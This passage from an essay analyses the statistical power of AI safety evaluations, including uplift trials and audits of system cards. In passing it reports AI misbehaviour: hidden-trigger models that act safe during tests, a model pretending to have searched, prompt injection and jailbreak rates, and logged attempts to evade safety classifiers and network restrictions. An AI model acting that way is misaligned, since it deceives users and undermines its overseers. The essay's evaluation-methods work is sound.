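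Each of these methods works only if there is some warning before the failure, either because the most dangerous requests follow a smooth curve or because some behaviour gradually gets worse. The password example may give no such warning. An agent without memory cannot publish a password from an earlier session, so testing it on thousands of requests would produce a smooth curve with no information about the agent with memory. The evaluator can still use these methods within the fourth cell, but has to choose that cell first.

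### Conditions that the test never contained

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) quantifies this limit for a model that behaves exactly like a safe one unless a hidden condition is present. If the condition occurs in a fraction ε of tests, evaluators need about 3/ε tests to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

Suppose the condition occurs in one test in 10,000 but is always present in real use, where it always causes harm. An evaluator who runs 1,000 random tests has a 90% chance of never seeing it. Srivastava proves that, for any way of estimating the risk from those tests, the average error exceeds 20 percentage points for some model. This is a worst case, but a realistic worry if customers can switch on a component that the tests left off. A factorial experiment avoids the problem for conditions the evaluator has thought of, because the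 evaluator sets them deliberately.

Even tests based on real conversations can miss a new combination. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. The predicted rates of misbehaviour had a correlation, on a logarithmic scale, of 0.91 with the rates after release. The researchers set their detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the same figure the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations.

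Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 in predicting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They also acknowledge that old conversations may not reveal risks from a model's new abilities. For example, if no earlier model had both memory and a code tool, the old conversations would contain no data for the cell that combines them.

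### Failures that take several steps

An evaluator can sometimes avoid waiting for a rare failure by dividing it into steps and testing each one separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) finds that when the agent never succeeds at any step, what these tests show depends heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt.

Suppose a harmful task has four steps, the agent succeeds at each step 5% of the time, and it can attempt 40 steps in total, including retries. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it has about a 0.02% chance of finishing. If it keeps the steps it has completed, the chance is about 14%. A memory component that preserved progress would therefore make the agent about 600 times as likely to finish, even if its success rate at each step stayed at 5%.

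Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that failed all ten tests of each of four steps. With 97.5% confidence, its chance of finishing the whole task is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the separate tests. The tests can't check this assumption, and an interaction between components could easily make it false. For instance, information saved during the first step might make the third step much easier, but an evaluator who starts the agent at the third step would not see that. Evaluators therefore still need some runs of the complete task.

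### When one sighting is enough

If a developer has claimed that an agent can't publish stored passwords, one confirmed case disproves the claim. The evaluator should read the transcript, check that the failure happened and try to reproduce it, but can tell the developer without first finding a statistically significant interaction. Switching off one of the components while the investigation continues may have very little downside.

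If the claim is about a rate, however, a single failure can favour the lower of two possible rates. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. In 520 runs, the evaluator would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower one. Kaur calculates that seeing exactly one failure shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about seven.

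Kaur also shows how the number of failure-free runs to require depends on how bad a mistake would be. If both rates are equally likely at first, and releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, it takes 915 failure-free runs to justify release. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 0.05% under the same assumptions takes 9,204 such runs.

Skilled testers can need far fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a team of testers would report a problem in 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If this team searches once and finds nothing, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean runs of an ordinary test for a 0.1% failure rate. The evaluator can measure the team's success rate by giving it a model with a known failure. For a conjunctive failure, this could be an agent modified to misbehave only when memory and the code tool are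 both on.

False alarms matter more when the judge that scores the runs makes mistakes and the developer acts on every flag. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs in the 7,680-run experiment on ten components, it will produce about eight false alarms. Each flagged run has about half the components switched on, so the eight runs will include about 40 of the 45 possible pairs. A developer who banned every pair found in a flagged run would have almost no combinations left, although reading the eight transcripts might have been enough to find the judge's mistakes.

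## Trials with human participants

The evaluations described so far test AI systems on their own, but many of the harms developers worry about involve a person using AI as an assistant. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI system. The most important interaction in such a trial is usually between AI help and the user's skill. If AI mostly helps beginners, it increases the number of people who could attempt something harmful, whereas if it mostly helps people with some training, the group is smaller but more likely to succeed.

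Researchers disagree about whether AI helps novices or more skilled users more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Other researchers expect "skill levelling", in which AI brings weaker users closer to stronger ones.

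Interaction effects are hardest to establish in uplift trials. Unlike a language model, a person who has solved a problem once can't attempt it afresh. People also differ widely in ability and effort, which adds noise. Researchers can't randomly assign skill, so even a clear interaction with skill might be due to something else that skilled people have in common, such as motivation.

### The Active Site trial

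The largest public trial of laboratory work shows how much effort such trials take. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation. It was unclear whether beginners could use that knowledge to succeed at laboratory work. For the trial, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, for a total of up to about 24,000 hours across all participants.

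The main outcome was completing three tasks that together model the core of a workflow for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The published report, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gives the rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial, which the table compares with the results.

| Task | Planned: internet only | Planned: with AI | Observed: internet only | Observed: with AI |
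| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (harmless virus) | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed all three tasks, five without AI and four with it. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for 90% power. When they recalculated power using the success rate they saw in the internet group, they found about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling.

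Like the planners of the Active Site trial, experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study expected far too many completions, 12% without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters considered a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The original trial had over 95% power to detect a fivefold increase in completions if the increase applied to everyone.

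The trial could easily have missed the same increase if it had occurred only in a subgroup. Suppose AI makes a quarter of participants five times as likely to finish and does nothing for the rest. If everyone's completion rate without AI is 6.6%, overall completion only doubles, to 13.2%, and the trial would have had roughly 40% power to detect that. An interaction can therefore cause a trial to miss a dangerous effect, even if the trial wasn't designed to study interactions.

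### What its tests for interactions could have found

The researchers looked for interactions only on the cell-culture task, because too few people completed the others. They tested whether the effect of AI depended on prior biology experience, prior experience with language models, nonverbal reasoning or the number of YouTube searches. None of the four tests was significant, and the researchers concluded that the analyses "identified no subgroups showing substantially different treatment effects".

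The trial had too few participants to establish that AI helped everyone about equally. On this task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference of 13.6 percentage points before rounding. Suppose AI helped the less experienced half of participants by 17 points and the more experienced half by 10.2. The interaction would be 6.8 points, half the average effect. With about 38 people in each of the four cells, its standard error would be 15.5 points, and the trial would have detected it about 7% of the time, only slightly above the 5% false-positive rate.

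Detecting that interaction with 80% power would take about 6,300 participants, or 41 times as many as the trial had. This is again about 16 times the number needed to detect the 13.6-point average effect, which is about 390. The smallest interaction the trial could reliably detect was about 44 points. An interaction that large would mean that AI raised success by 36 points in one half of the participants and lowered it by 8 in the other.

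Even if participants had completed the full workflow as often as the researchers expected, the minimum detectable interaction on the main outcome would still have been about 40 points, almost twice the effect of AI that they hoped to find.

The published tests treat experience as a continuous score instead of splitting people into halves. Each additional standard deviation of biology experience multiplies AI's effect on the odds of success by an estimated 0.68 (95% interval 0.34 to 1.36). For an average participant, AI multiplied the odds by about 1.8. The table shows what the interval implies for people one standard deviation below and above the average.

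| Interaction per standard deviation | AI's effect on the odds, less experienced | AI's effect on the odds, more experienced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.34 (lower limit) | × 5.3 | × 0.6 |
| 0.68 (estimate) | × 2.6 | × 1.2 |
| 1.36 (upper limit) | × 1.3 | × 2.4 |

The data are thus compatible with AI greatly helping beginners and hindering others, but also with more experienced people gaining the most, so the trial doesn't support either side of the disagreement about skill.

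Even a narrow interval would have been weak evidence about experts, because Active Site deliberately recruited novices, and 84% of them scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. "More experienced" here means a few more points near the bottom of the scale. The score also barely predicted success on the cell-culture task, so it may not have measured the relevant skills.

Nonverbal reasoning did predict success. The odds ratios in the two groups were almost identical (1.95 and 1.84), and the direct test found no sign of a difference. The relationship was significant in the internet group (*P* = 0.020) but not in the AI group (*P* = 0.075), and inferring a difference between the groups from that would be the mistake Simonsohn warned about. The researchers gave the reasoning test at the end of the study, when only 127 people took it, so the result leaves out many of those who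 had dropped out. YouTube searches are a worse choice of factor, since having a chatbot probably changes how often people search for videos.

### Studies with missing groups

A study of how AI and skill interact needs four groups: less skilled people with and without AI, and more skilled people with and without AI. Most recent studies lack at least one of them.

The trial that comes closest to a complete design tested hacking. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 157 people in different skill tiers attempt three chains of tasks, half of them with AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. The RAND researchers call this "limited evidence" that novices gain more.

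The trial provides only limited evidence of an interaction. If the participants were split evenly between two tiers and success rates were near 50%, the 13-point interaction would have a standard error of about 16 points and a 95% interval from about −18 to +44. Rates nearer 0% or 100% would make the estimate more precise, but confirming a 13-point interaction would still take well over 1,000 people. The harder chains provide even less information, because almost nobody finished them with or without AI.

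Aguirre and colleagues also compared how fast people worked. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. This comparison was not statistically significant, and it includes only people who finished. If AI lets weaker novices finish, but slowly, they lower the average speed of novices with AI, so the true gain in speed could be larger.

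AI can make a much bigger difference on written and coding tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people questions from eight sets of computer-based biology problems. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

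Most of the evidence on the six written sets comes from only ten people without a science or engineering background, who alternated between working with and without AI. Five of these sets had two participants per question and the sixth had one. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did the coding and long-form tasks, usually one task each. Because background and type of task varied together, the study can't show whether technical people gain more from AI or AI is more useful for some tasks.

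Adding questions would give a better estimate of how much those ten people gained on average, but the sample size would still be ten. Even with perfect measurements of each person's skill and gain, the study would have had only about 30% power to detect a correlation of 0.5 between the two. It would have needed about 29 people for 80% power.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their novices with experts who had no AI. On a virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. AI took novices past the experts, but the study did not test experts with AI. If AI added the same 22.6 points for them, they would score 44.8%. If it only brought them up to the novices' 27.7%, it would add 5.5 points, and the interaction would be −17 points. Engineers who change one factor at a time also fail to test both changes together, and experts with AI are arguably the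 group that should worry biosecurity specialists most.

Developers' own tests often have the opposite gap. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safeguards) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists, but all five used AI.

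The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concludes that generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap" in this scenario. This implies an interaction, with AI helping generalists more than specialists, but no team worked without AI, so the trial didn't measure how large the gap was to begin with. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, which is useful evidence but much weaker than a control group would provide.

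Five teams are also too few to show a difference between specialists and generalists. There are ten possible pairs of ranks for the two specialist teams, so even if they had come first and second, that would happen by chance one time in ten. A rank-based test therefore could not have been significant at the 5% level.

The system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial that does have a control group. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a protocol for a difficult virology task, and graders counted how many of 18 critical failures each protocol contained. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also did the task five times as an agent, without a person. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures and did significantly better than the internet group. People using Opus 4.6 averaged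 6.6 failures, and the agent alone averaged 4.0.

This is reasonable evidence that Mythos Preview helped, but all the participants were highly trained. If Anthropic had added novices in the same numbers, six without AI and twelve with Mythos Preview, the minimum detectable interaction between training and AI access would have been about two standard deviations, which is very large. Comparisons with other trials don't help much either. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, but they had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours.

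In a second trial described in the same card, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write catastrophic scenarios, with no control group at all.

Expert panels give conflicting opinions about the interaction. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may just be worse at noticing errors outside their own field. In tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Panels are also small. Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it zero out of four. Given this much disagreement, I would put little weight on any panel's view of who benefits most.

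*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon trial in which people with minimal training planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised with it on the second. The other two groups worked for one day only, one with AI and one without. The trial had no control group that revised its plans without AI, so the first group's improvement on the second day combines the effect of AI with the effect of having a second day.

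Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological domain. That result alone doesn't show that AI helps more there than in other domains. They also recruited only people within a narrow range of education, which makes the participants more alike but rules out any comparison by skill.

The table shows which of the four groups each study included, with numbers where they are available.

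| Study | Less skilled, no AI | Less skilled, AI | More skilled, no AI | More skilled, AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | 76 people | 77 people | – | – |
| Gupta and colleagues | yes | yes | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, virology test | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Anthropic, five teams | – | 3 teams | – | 2 teams |
| Anthropic, virology protocol | – | – | 6 people | 12 people |
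| Aguirre and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Getting more information from each participant

Recruiting 6,300 people for eight weeks of laboratory work is not realistic, so a better design has to do most of the work.

Recording the furthest stage each person reached adds the most statistical power when few people finish. Suppose 10% finish and the rest are spread evenly over five earlier stages. If AI multiplies the odds of getting past each stage by the same amount, an analysis of the furthest stage reached needs about 28% as many people as an analysis of who finished to achieve the same power. In the Active Site trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96% on each of four tasks.

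However, the assumption that the effect is equal at every stage may be wrong. The AI group was behind only in completing molecular cloning. Aguirre and colleagues likewise found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. A measure of progress could therefore show a large benefit from AI that helps people start but rarely helps them finish.

In a crossover trial, each person does one task with AI and a different but equally hard task without it, in random order. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation in ability. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, estimating the interaction between AI and skill takes about 1,600 people, a quarter of the roughly 6,300 needed when each person is tested only once. Testing everyone twice would halve the number even if the scores were uncorrelated.

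Crossover trials suit short tasks best. Someone who learns a technique from AI in the first month still knows it in the second, which makes AI look less useful for people who had it first. If skilled people remember more, this could create an apparent interaction between skill and AI access. Randomizing the order lets researchers check for the problem but doesn't remove it. A group that works without AI throughout would show how much people improve with practice.

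Researchers should test participants' skill before assigning them to groups. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes an education experiment that used an exam to classify people as novice or advanced, then randomly assigned them to study with or without a language model. Keeping the exam score itself in the analysis is better still, because splitting a bell-shaped range of scores at the middle discards information, and making up for the loss takes about 57% more people.

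A wide range of skill helps even more. If the benefit of AI changes steadily with skill, doubling the spread of skill among participants doubles the interaction and cuts the number of people needed to a quarter. Together with the crossover, that would reduce the number from 6,300 to about 400. Recruiting only university students, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts most studies will do, narrows the range and increases the number needed. But a trial needs people with basic training as well as complete beginners and leading experts, so that it can test the biosecurity review's suggestion that people with basic training may gain more than novices.

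*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, warns that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours and that search engines increasingly include AI answers. If a fifth of the control group gets the full benefit of AI in these ways, every measured effect shrinks by a fifth, and the trial needs 56% more people to keep the same power. The problem is worse if skilled people break the rules more often. Suppose AI adds 20 points for everyone, but 40% of the skilled control group secretly uses it. The trial would then show a gain of only 12 points for skilled people and wrongly suggest that AI helps novices more. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network, and only 4 of the 76 people in its internet group reported using any.

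Pooling results across tasks helped in the Active Site trial. In a hierarchical model of all five tasks, AI multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling trials could also help detect interactions, but only if each trial includes people of different skill levels. Comparing a trial of novices with a separate trial of experts would confound skill with differences in the AI model, the tasks and the year.

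GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the people behind the Active Site trial, recommends running such trials every six months and says that the main obstacle is finding talented staff, not money. At that pace, 41 trials like the first would take about 20 years, and by then the models tested in the early ones would be long obsolete. Three trials that shared a skill test, a crossover design and a wide range of participants could reach the 400 people in a year and a half. Developers would still release several generations of models in that time, so the pooled result would be an average over them.

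## Checking whether a published evaluation could have found a dangerous combination

Most people who rely on an evaluation did not help design it. A regulator or customer who reads that a model stayed below a danger threshold needs to know whether the evaluation could have produced any other result. They can often check this in a few minutes using the published numbers.

### A five-step audit

1. List the combinations that would matter, using the developer's own threat models where possible.
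2. For each combination, draw a table of the cells and mark the ones the evaluator ran with the same items, scoring and model version.
3. Count the independent items in each cell, allowing for related ones, and the runs per item.
4. Calculate the standard error of the interaction and multiply it by 2.8 to get the minimum detectable interaction.
5. Compare that figure with the smallest interaction that would change a decision.

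Developers sometimes list the combinations themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a threat model with three conditions: people rely heavily on an AI system, the system has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has some ability to pursue goals on its own and hide what it is doing. If each condition is a factor that is either present or absent, there are eight cells, and the threat model concerns only the one with all three present.

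OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against filling an empty cell with a score from an older report, because graders, datasets and policies change between reports.

If the report gives margins of error, a reader can calculate the smallest interaction the evaluation could reliably detect. Suppose an agent scores 62% ± 6 with neither memory nor a code tool, 70% ± 6 with memory only, 68% ± 6 with the code tool only and 81% ± 5 with both (95% intervals). The estimated interaction is 81 − 68 − 70 + 62 = 5 points. Its margin is the square root of the sum of the four squared margins, √(36 + 36 + 36 + 25), or about 11.5 points. Multiplying that margin by 1.43 (2.8 ÷ 1.96) gives a minimum detectable interaction of about 16 points. If a 10-point interaction would matter, this evaluation was too small to detect it reliably.

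If the report gives only the number of items per cell, *n*, the reader can use the worst case from the sample-size section, 2.8/√*n*. Both shortcuts treat the cells as independent samples. The smallest detectable interaction is usually smaller than they suggest if every cell used the same items, and larger if many of the items are related or the margins of error reflect only reruns of the same items. If one of the four cells is missing, the interaction can't be estimated.

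The last step sometimes shows that an interaction wouldn't affect a decision. Anthropic already treats Opus 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and applies the matching safeguards. No interaction between the model's capabilities could change that decision, although a component that helped users get around the safeguards would.

In other cases, the reader has no threshold score to compare the result with. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the biological tests of Anthropic's newest model. He agrees that the model did not cross the next threshold but argues that Anthropic should make clear what higher score would have crossed it. Without that score, a reader can calculate what the tests could detect but can't judge whether that was good enough.

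### Reading "not significant" as "absent"

The more power a test has, the more reassuring a non-significant interaction should be. Suppose one in five pairs of components interact. After a non-significant result from a test with 80% power, the chance that the tested pair interacts falls from 20% to 5%. With 8% power, as in the 50-run experiment on the mild version of the agent, it falls only to 19.5%.

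The same caution applies to ordinary comparisons. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra generally handled image-based requests more safely than its predecessor, and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". Readers need the number of requests or a confidence interval to judge how large a regression the test could have missed.

### Comparing one significant effect with one that isn't

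In 2006, Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern gave a well-known example of the mistake Simonsohn described, which is to infer that two effects differ because only one is significant. One study estimates an effect of 25 and another estimates an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first result is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which chance could easily produce.

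In a 2011 paper, Sander Nieuwenhuis, Birte Forstmann and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers checked 513 neuroscience articles from five leading journals for this mistake. It could have occurred in 157 of the articles, and it did occur in 79 of those, about half.

Finding that two effects are both significant also doesn't show that they are equal. If a tool adds 10 points without memory and 30 with it, a large enough evaluation will find both effects significant, even though they differ by 20 points.

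### Showing that an interaction is too small to matter

An evaluator who wants to claim that no important interaction exists needs an equivalence test. The usual version starts by setting a margin, the smallest interaction that would matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the interaction is below the positive margin and above the negative margin. If each test has a 5% error rate, both succeed when the whole 90% confidence interval for the interaction lies between the margins.

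For the agent with a 30% danger threshold, the smallest interaction that mattered was 10 points. The table gives hypothetical results from a small and a large experiment.

| | 50 runs per cell | 435 runs per cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes with neither component | 5 | 44 |
| Successes with memory | 7 | 65 |
| Successes with the code tool | 8 | 66 |
| Successes with both | 10 | 91 |
| Estimated interaction | 0 points | +0.9 points |
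| Standard error | 10.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 90% interval | −16.5 to +16.5 | −4.7 to +6.6 |
| Rules out 10 points in either direction | No | Yes |

Both experiments would report "no significant interaction", but only the large one supports the claim that any interaction is smaller than 10 points. The small experiment's estimate is exactly zero, but its interval is 33 points wide, so it could not have fitted between −10 and +10 points whatever the estimate had been.

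An evaluator who only wants to know whether the components reinforce each other can ignore the negative margin and check that the upper limit is below 10 points. If there is no interaction, about 310 runs per cell give an 80% chance of passing this check. If the true interaction is 5 points, an 80% chance requires about 1,320 runs per cell, because the estimate will usually be closer to the margin.

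Claiming that all 45 pairs of ten components stay below the margin does not require a stricter threshold for each test. Every test has to succeed, so if a pair really exceeds the margin, the chance of wrongly making the claim is at most 5%. But one unlucky estimate is enough to prevent the claim, so an 80% chance that all 45 tests succeed takes about 2.9 times as much data as an 80% chance that a given test succeeds.

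The evaluator must choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, an evaluator who sees an upper limit of 6.6 points could declare 7 points harmless. The tasks also need to be of suitable difficulty. If a task is so hard that the agent fails every run in all four cells, the usual formula gives an interaction of zero with a standard error of zero. The equivalence test then succeeds automatically, even though the evaluation provides no information about easier tasks.

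### Auditing current evaluations

The UK's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last attempt, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

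Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. The evaluation tested only one network, so its sample size is one for conclusions about company networks in general.

The researchers also varied only the model. They switched off the cyber safeguards in every run, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network. The results therefore can't show how much safeguards or a security team would reduce the models' success. Thesis9 also mentions a setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Measuring how much the error helped would require runs without it.

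If the institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra 12 more times, this time against active defenders, it could detect a large interaction. Five or more failures would differ significantly from the original 12 successes. The chance of that would be about 81% if defenders halved the success rate, but only 16% if they cut it to 75%. GPT-5.6 Sol already fails without defenders, so its success rate can't fall further, and any drop for GPT-6.2 Astra would equal the interaction between defenders and which of the two models is used.

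OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra are much larger. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison has only two cells, one for each model, so OpenAI would need to run both models with and without network access to find out whether Astra's advantage depends on it, for example.

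Suppose OpenAI ran all 54,000 tasks in each of those four cells, and monitors flagged about 0.1% of runs. The minimum detectable interaction would be about 0.08 percentage points, nearly as large as the flag rate. If network access raised Astra's flag rate by half and had no effect on Sol's, the experiment would miss the interaction more often than not. Its power would be even lower if many tasks came from the same codebases.

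OpenAI also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI's discussion of this result doesn't give the number of attacks, so a reader can't calculate a standard error from it. Suppose adding a component raised the failure rate from 0.21% to 1.21%, but only when another component was present. Detecting that interaction would take about 1,400 independent attacks per cell.

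Safeguards can interact too. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help, without the classifiers that screen requests in the finished product. Testing each layer separately can't show how well the layers work together. Suppose 4% of attacks get past the model and 5% get past the classifiers. Then 0.2% get past both if the failures are independent, and 4% do if every attack that gets past the model also gets past the classifiers.

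The card for Claude Opus 5 does include a comparison with crossed factors. Anthropic tested the model with and without the safety instructions it gives the model on claude.ai, and found that the instructions improved its handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. The two improvements may have differed in size. Suppose the instructions raised the rate of harmless responses from 98% to 99% in single-turn tests and from 85% to 92% in multi-turn tests. The interaction would be 6 percentage points, and detecting it would take about 500 conversations per cell. Measured in log-odds, the interaction would be almost zero, because the instructions roughly double the odds of a harmless response in both kinds of test. Conversation length is also an imperfect factor, because single-turn and multi-turn tests necessarily use different items.

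Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company also found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That rate is an average over all staff use of the model. If every attempt came from the 1% of completions in which the model had the most access to sensitive systems, the rate in that group could be nearly 1%. Anthropic could check this by breaking the rate down by level of access.

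Safeguards can be tested as a separate factor in Anthropic's newest model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable. Running the same items on both, with and without memory, would show whether memory makes the safeguards less effective, without the confounding that comes from comparing separately trained models.

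xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a model with two deployment modes, one of them single-agent. A hacking score from one mode doesn't measure performance in the other, so the reader should look for separate scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what developers disclose, describes one set of hacking tests with eight challenges covering reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security. If a developer ran all eight challenges once in each of four cells, the worst-case minimum detectable interaction would be 99 points. Even with unlimited reruns, the minimum would be about 14 points if the interaction varied as little between challenges as in the first paired example, and 43 points if it varied as much as in the second.

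| Evaluation | Cells compared | Independent items | What an interaction estimate would need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security Institute, Zero Energy | Three models | One network | A second factor, such as defenders, and more networks |
| OpenAI, coding simulation | Two models | Up to about 54,000 tasks | A second factor, and flag counts for all four cells |
| OpenAI, indirect prompt injection | Two models | Depends on how many attacks are distinct | A second factor, and the number of attacks |
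| Anthropic, harmful requests | Instructions on or off, in single-turn and multi-turn tests | Separate conversations | The rate and number of conversations for each cell |

### Is it enough to test the strongest configuration?

Some evaluators would say that this audit addresses the wrong question. If they worry that an agent with every component might be dangerous, they can test that agent, and they don't need to know how much each component contributed or whether the contributions are additive.

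Safety frameworks partly support this view, because they often define danger by what a whole system can do. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra reached its Critical level for cybersecurity because "with the right tools and access" it can both find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them. Anthropic's higher biological threshold depends on whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist throughout the design and deployment of a novel weapon. Success at the whole task is the most direct evidence that a model meets either definition.

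Testing the parts separately can also be misleading. Anthropic found that Opus 5 had improved at identifying software flaws but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. If an attack requires both steps and they succeed independently, raising the chance of finding a flaw from 60% to 80% adds 2 percentage points to the success rate of a model that can exploit 10% of flaws, but 10 points for one that can exploit half of them. A test of the full attack measures the combined success rate directly.

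The Zero Energy result shows that a direct test can need very little data when the answer is yes. Seven successes in 12 attempts would have shown that the success rate on that network exceeded 30%. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, a conclusion that did not require an interaction estimate.

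Showing that the success rate is low takes far more runs. With 12 attempts, only zero successes would show that the rate was below 30%, and an agent with a true rate of 25% has about a 3% chance of failing all 12.

The main objection is that evaluators often don't know which configuration is the strongest. The factorial experiments on agents found that adding components can make an agent worse, and that the best scaffold for one model may be a poor choice for another. The available components also change. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and added an appendix on September 29 about "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. An evaluator who tested the strongest agent available in early September would not have tested a dot.

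In a change made six days after publication, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The theoretical limit described earlier for hidden conditions supports this caution, because a single configuration may lack a condition required for a failure.

Interaction estimates predict untested configurations poorly when there are few components, although defenders cite such predictions as a reason to estimate interactions. Suppose an agent with three components succeeds 10% of the time with none of them, 15% with any one, 40% with memory and the code tool, and 20% with either of the other pairs. If there is no three-way interaction, the agent with all three should succeed 40 + 20 + 20 − 15 − 15 − 15 + 10 = 45% of the time. With 115 runs of each of those seven configurations, 805 in all, this prediction has a standard error of 9.5 points. Running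 the eighth configuration 115 times would give a standard error of 4.6 points, without assuming anything about three-way interactions.

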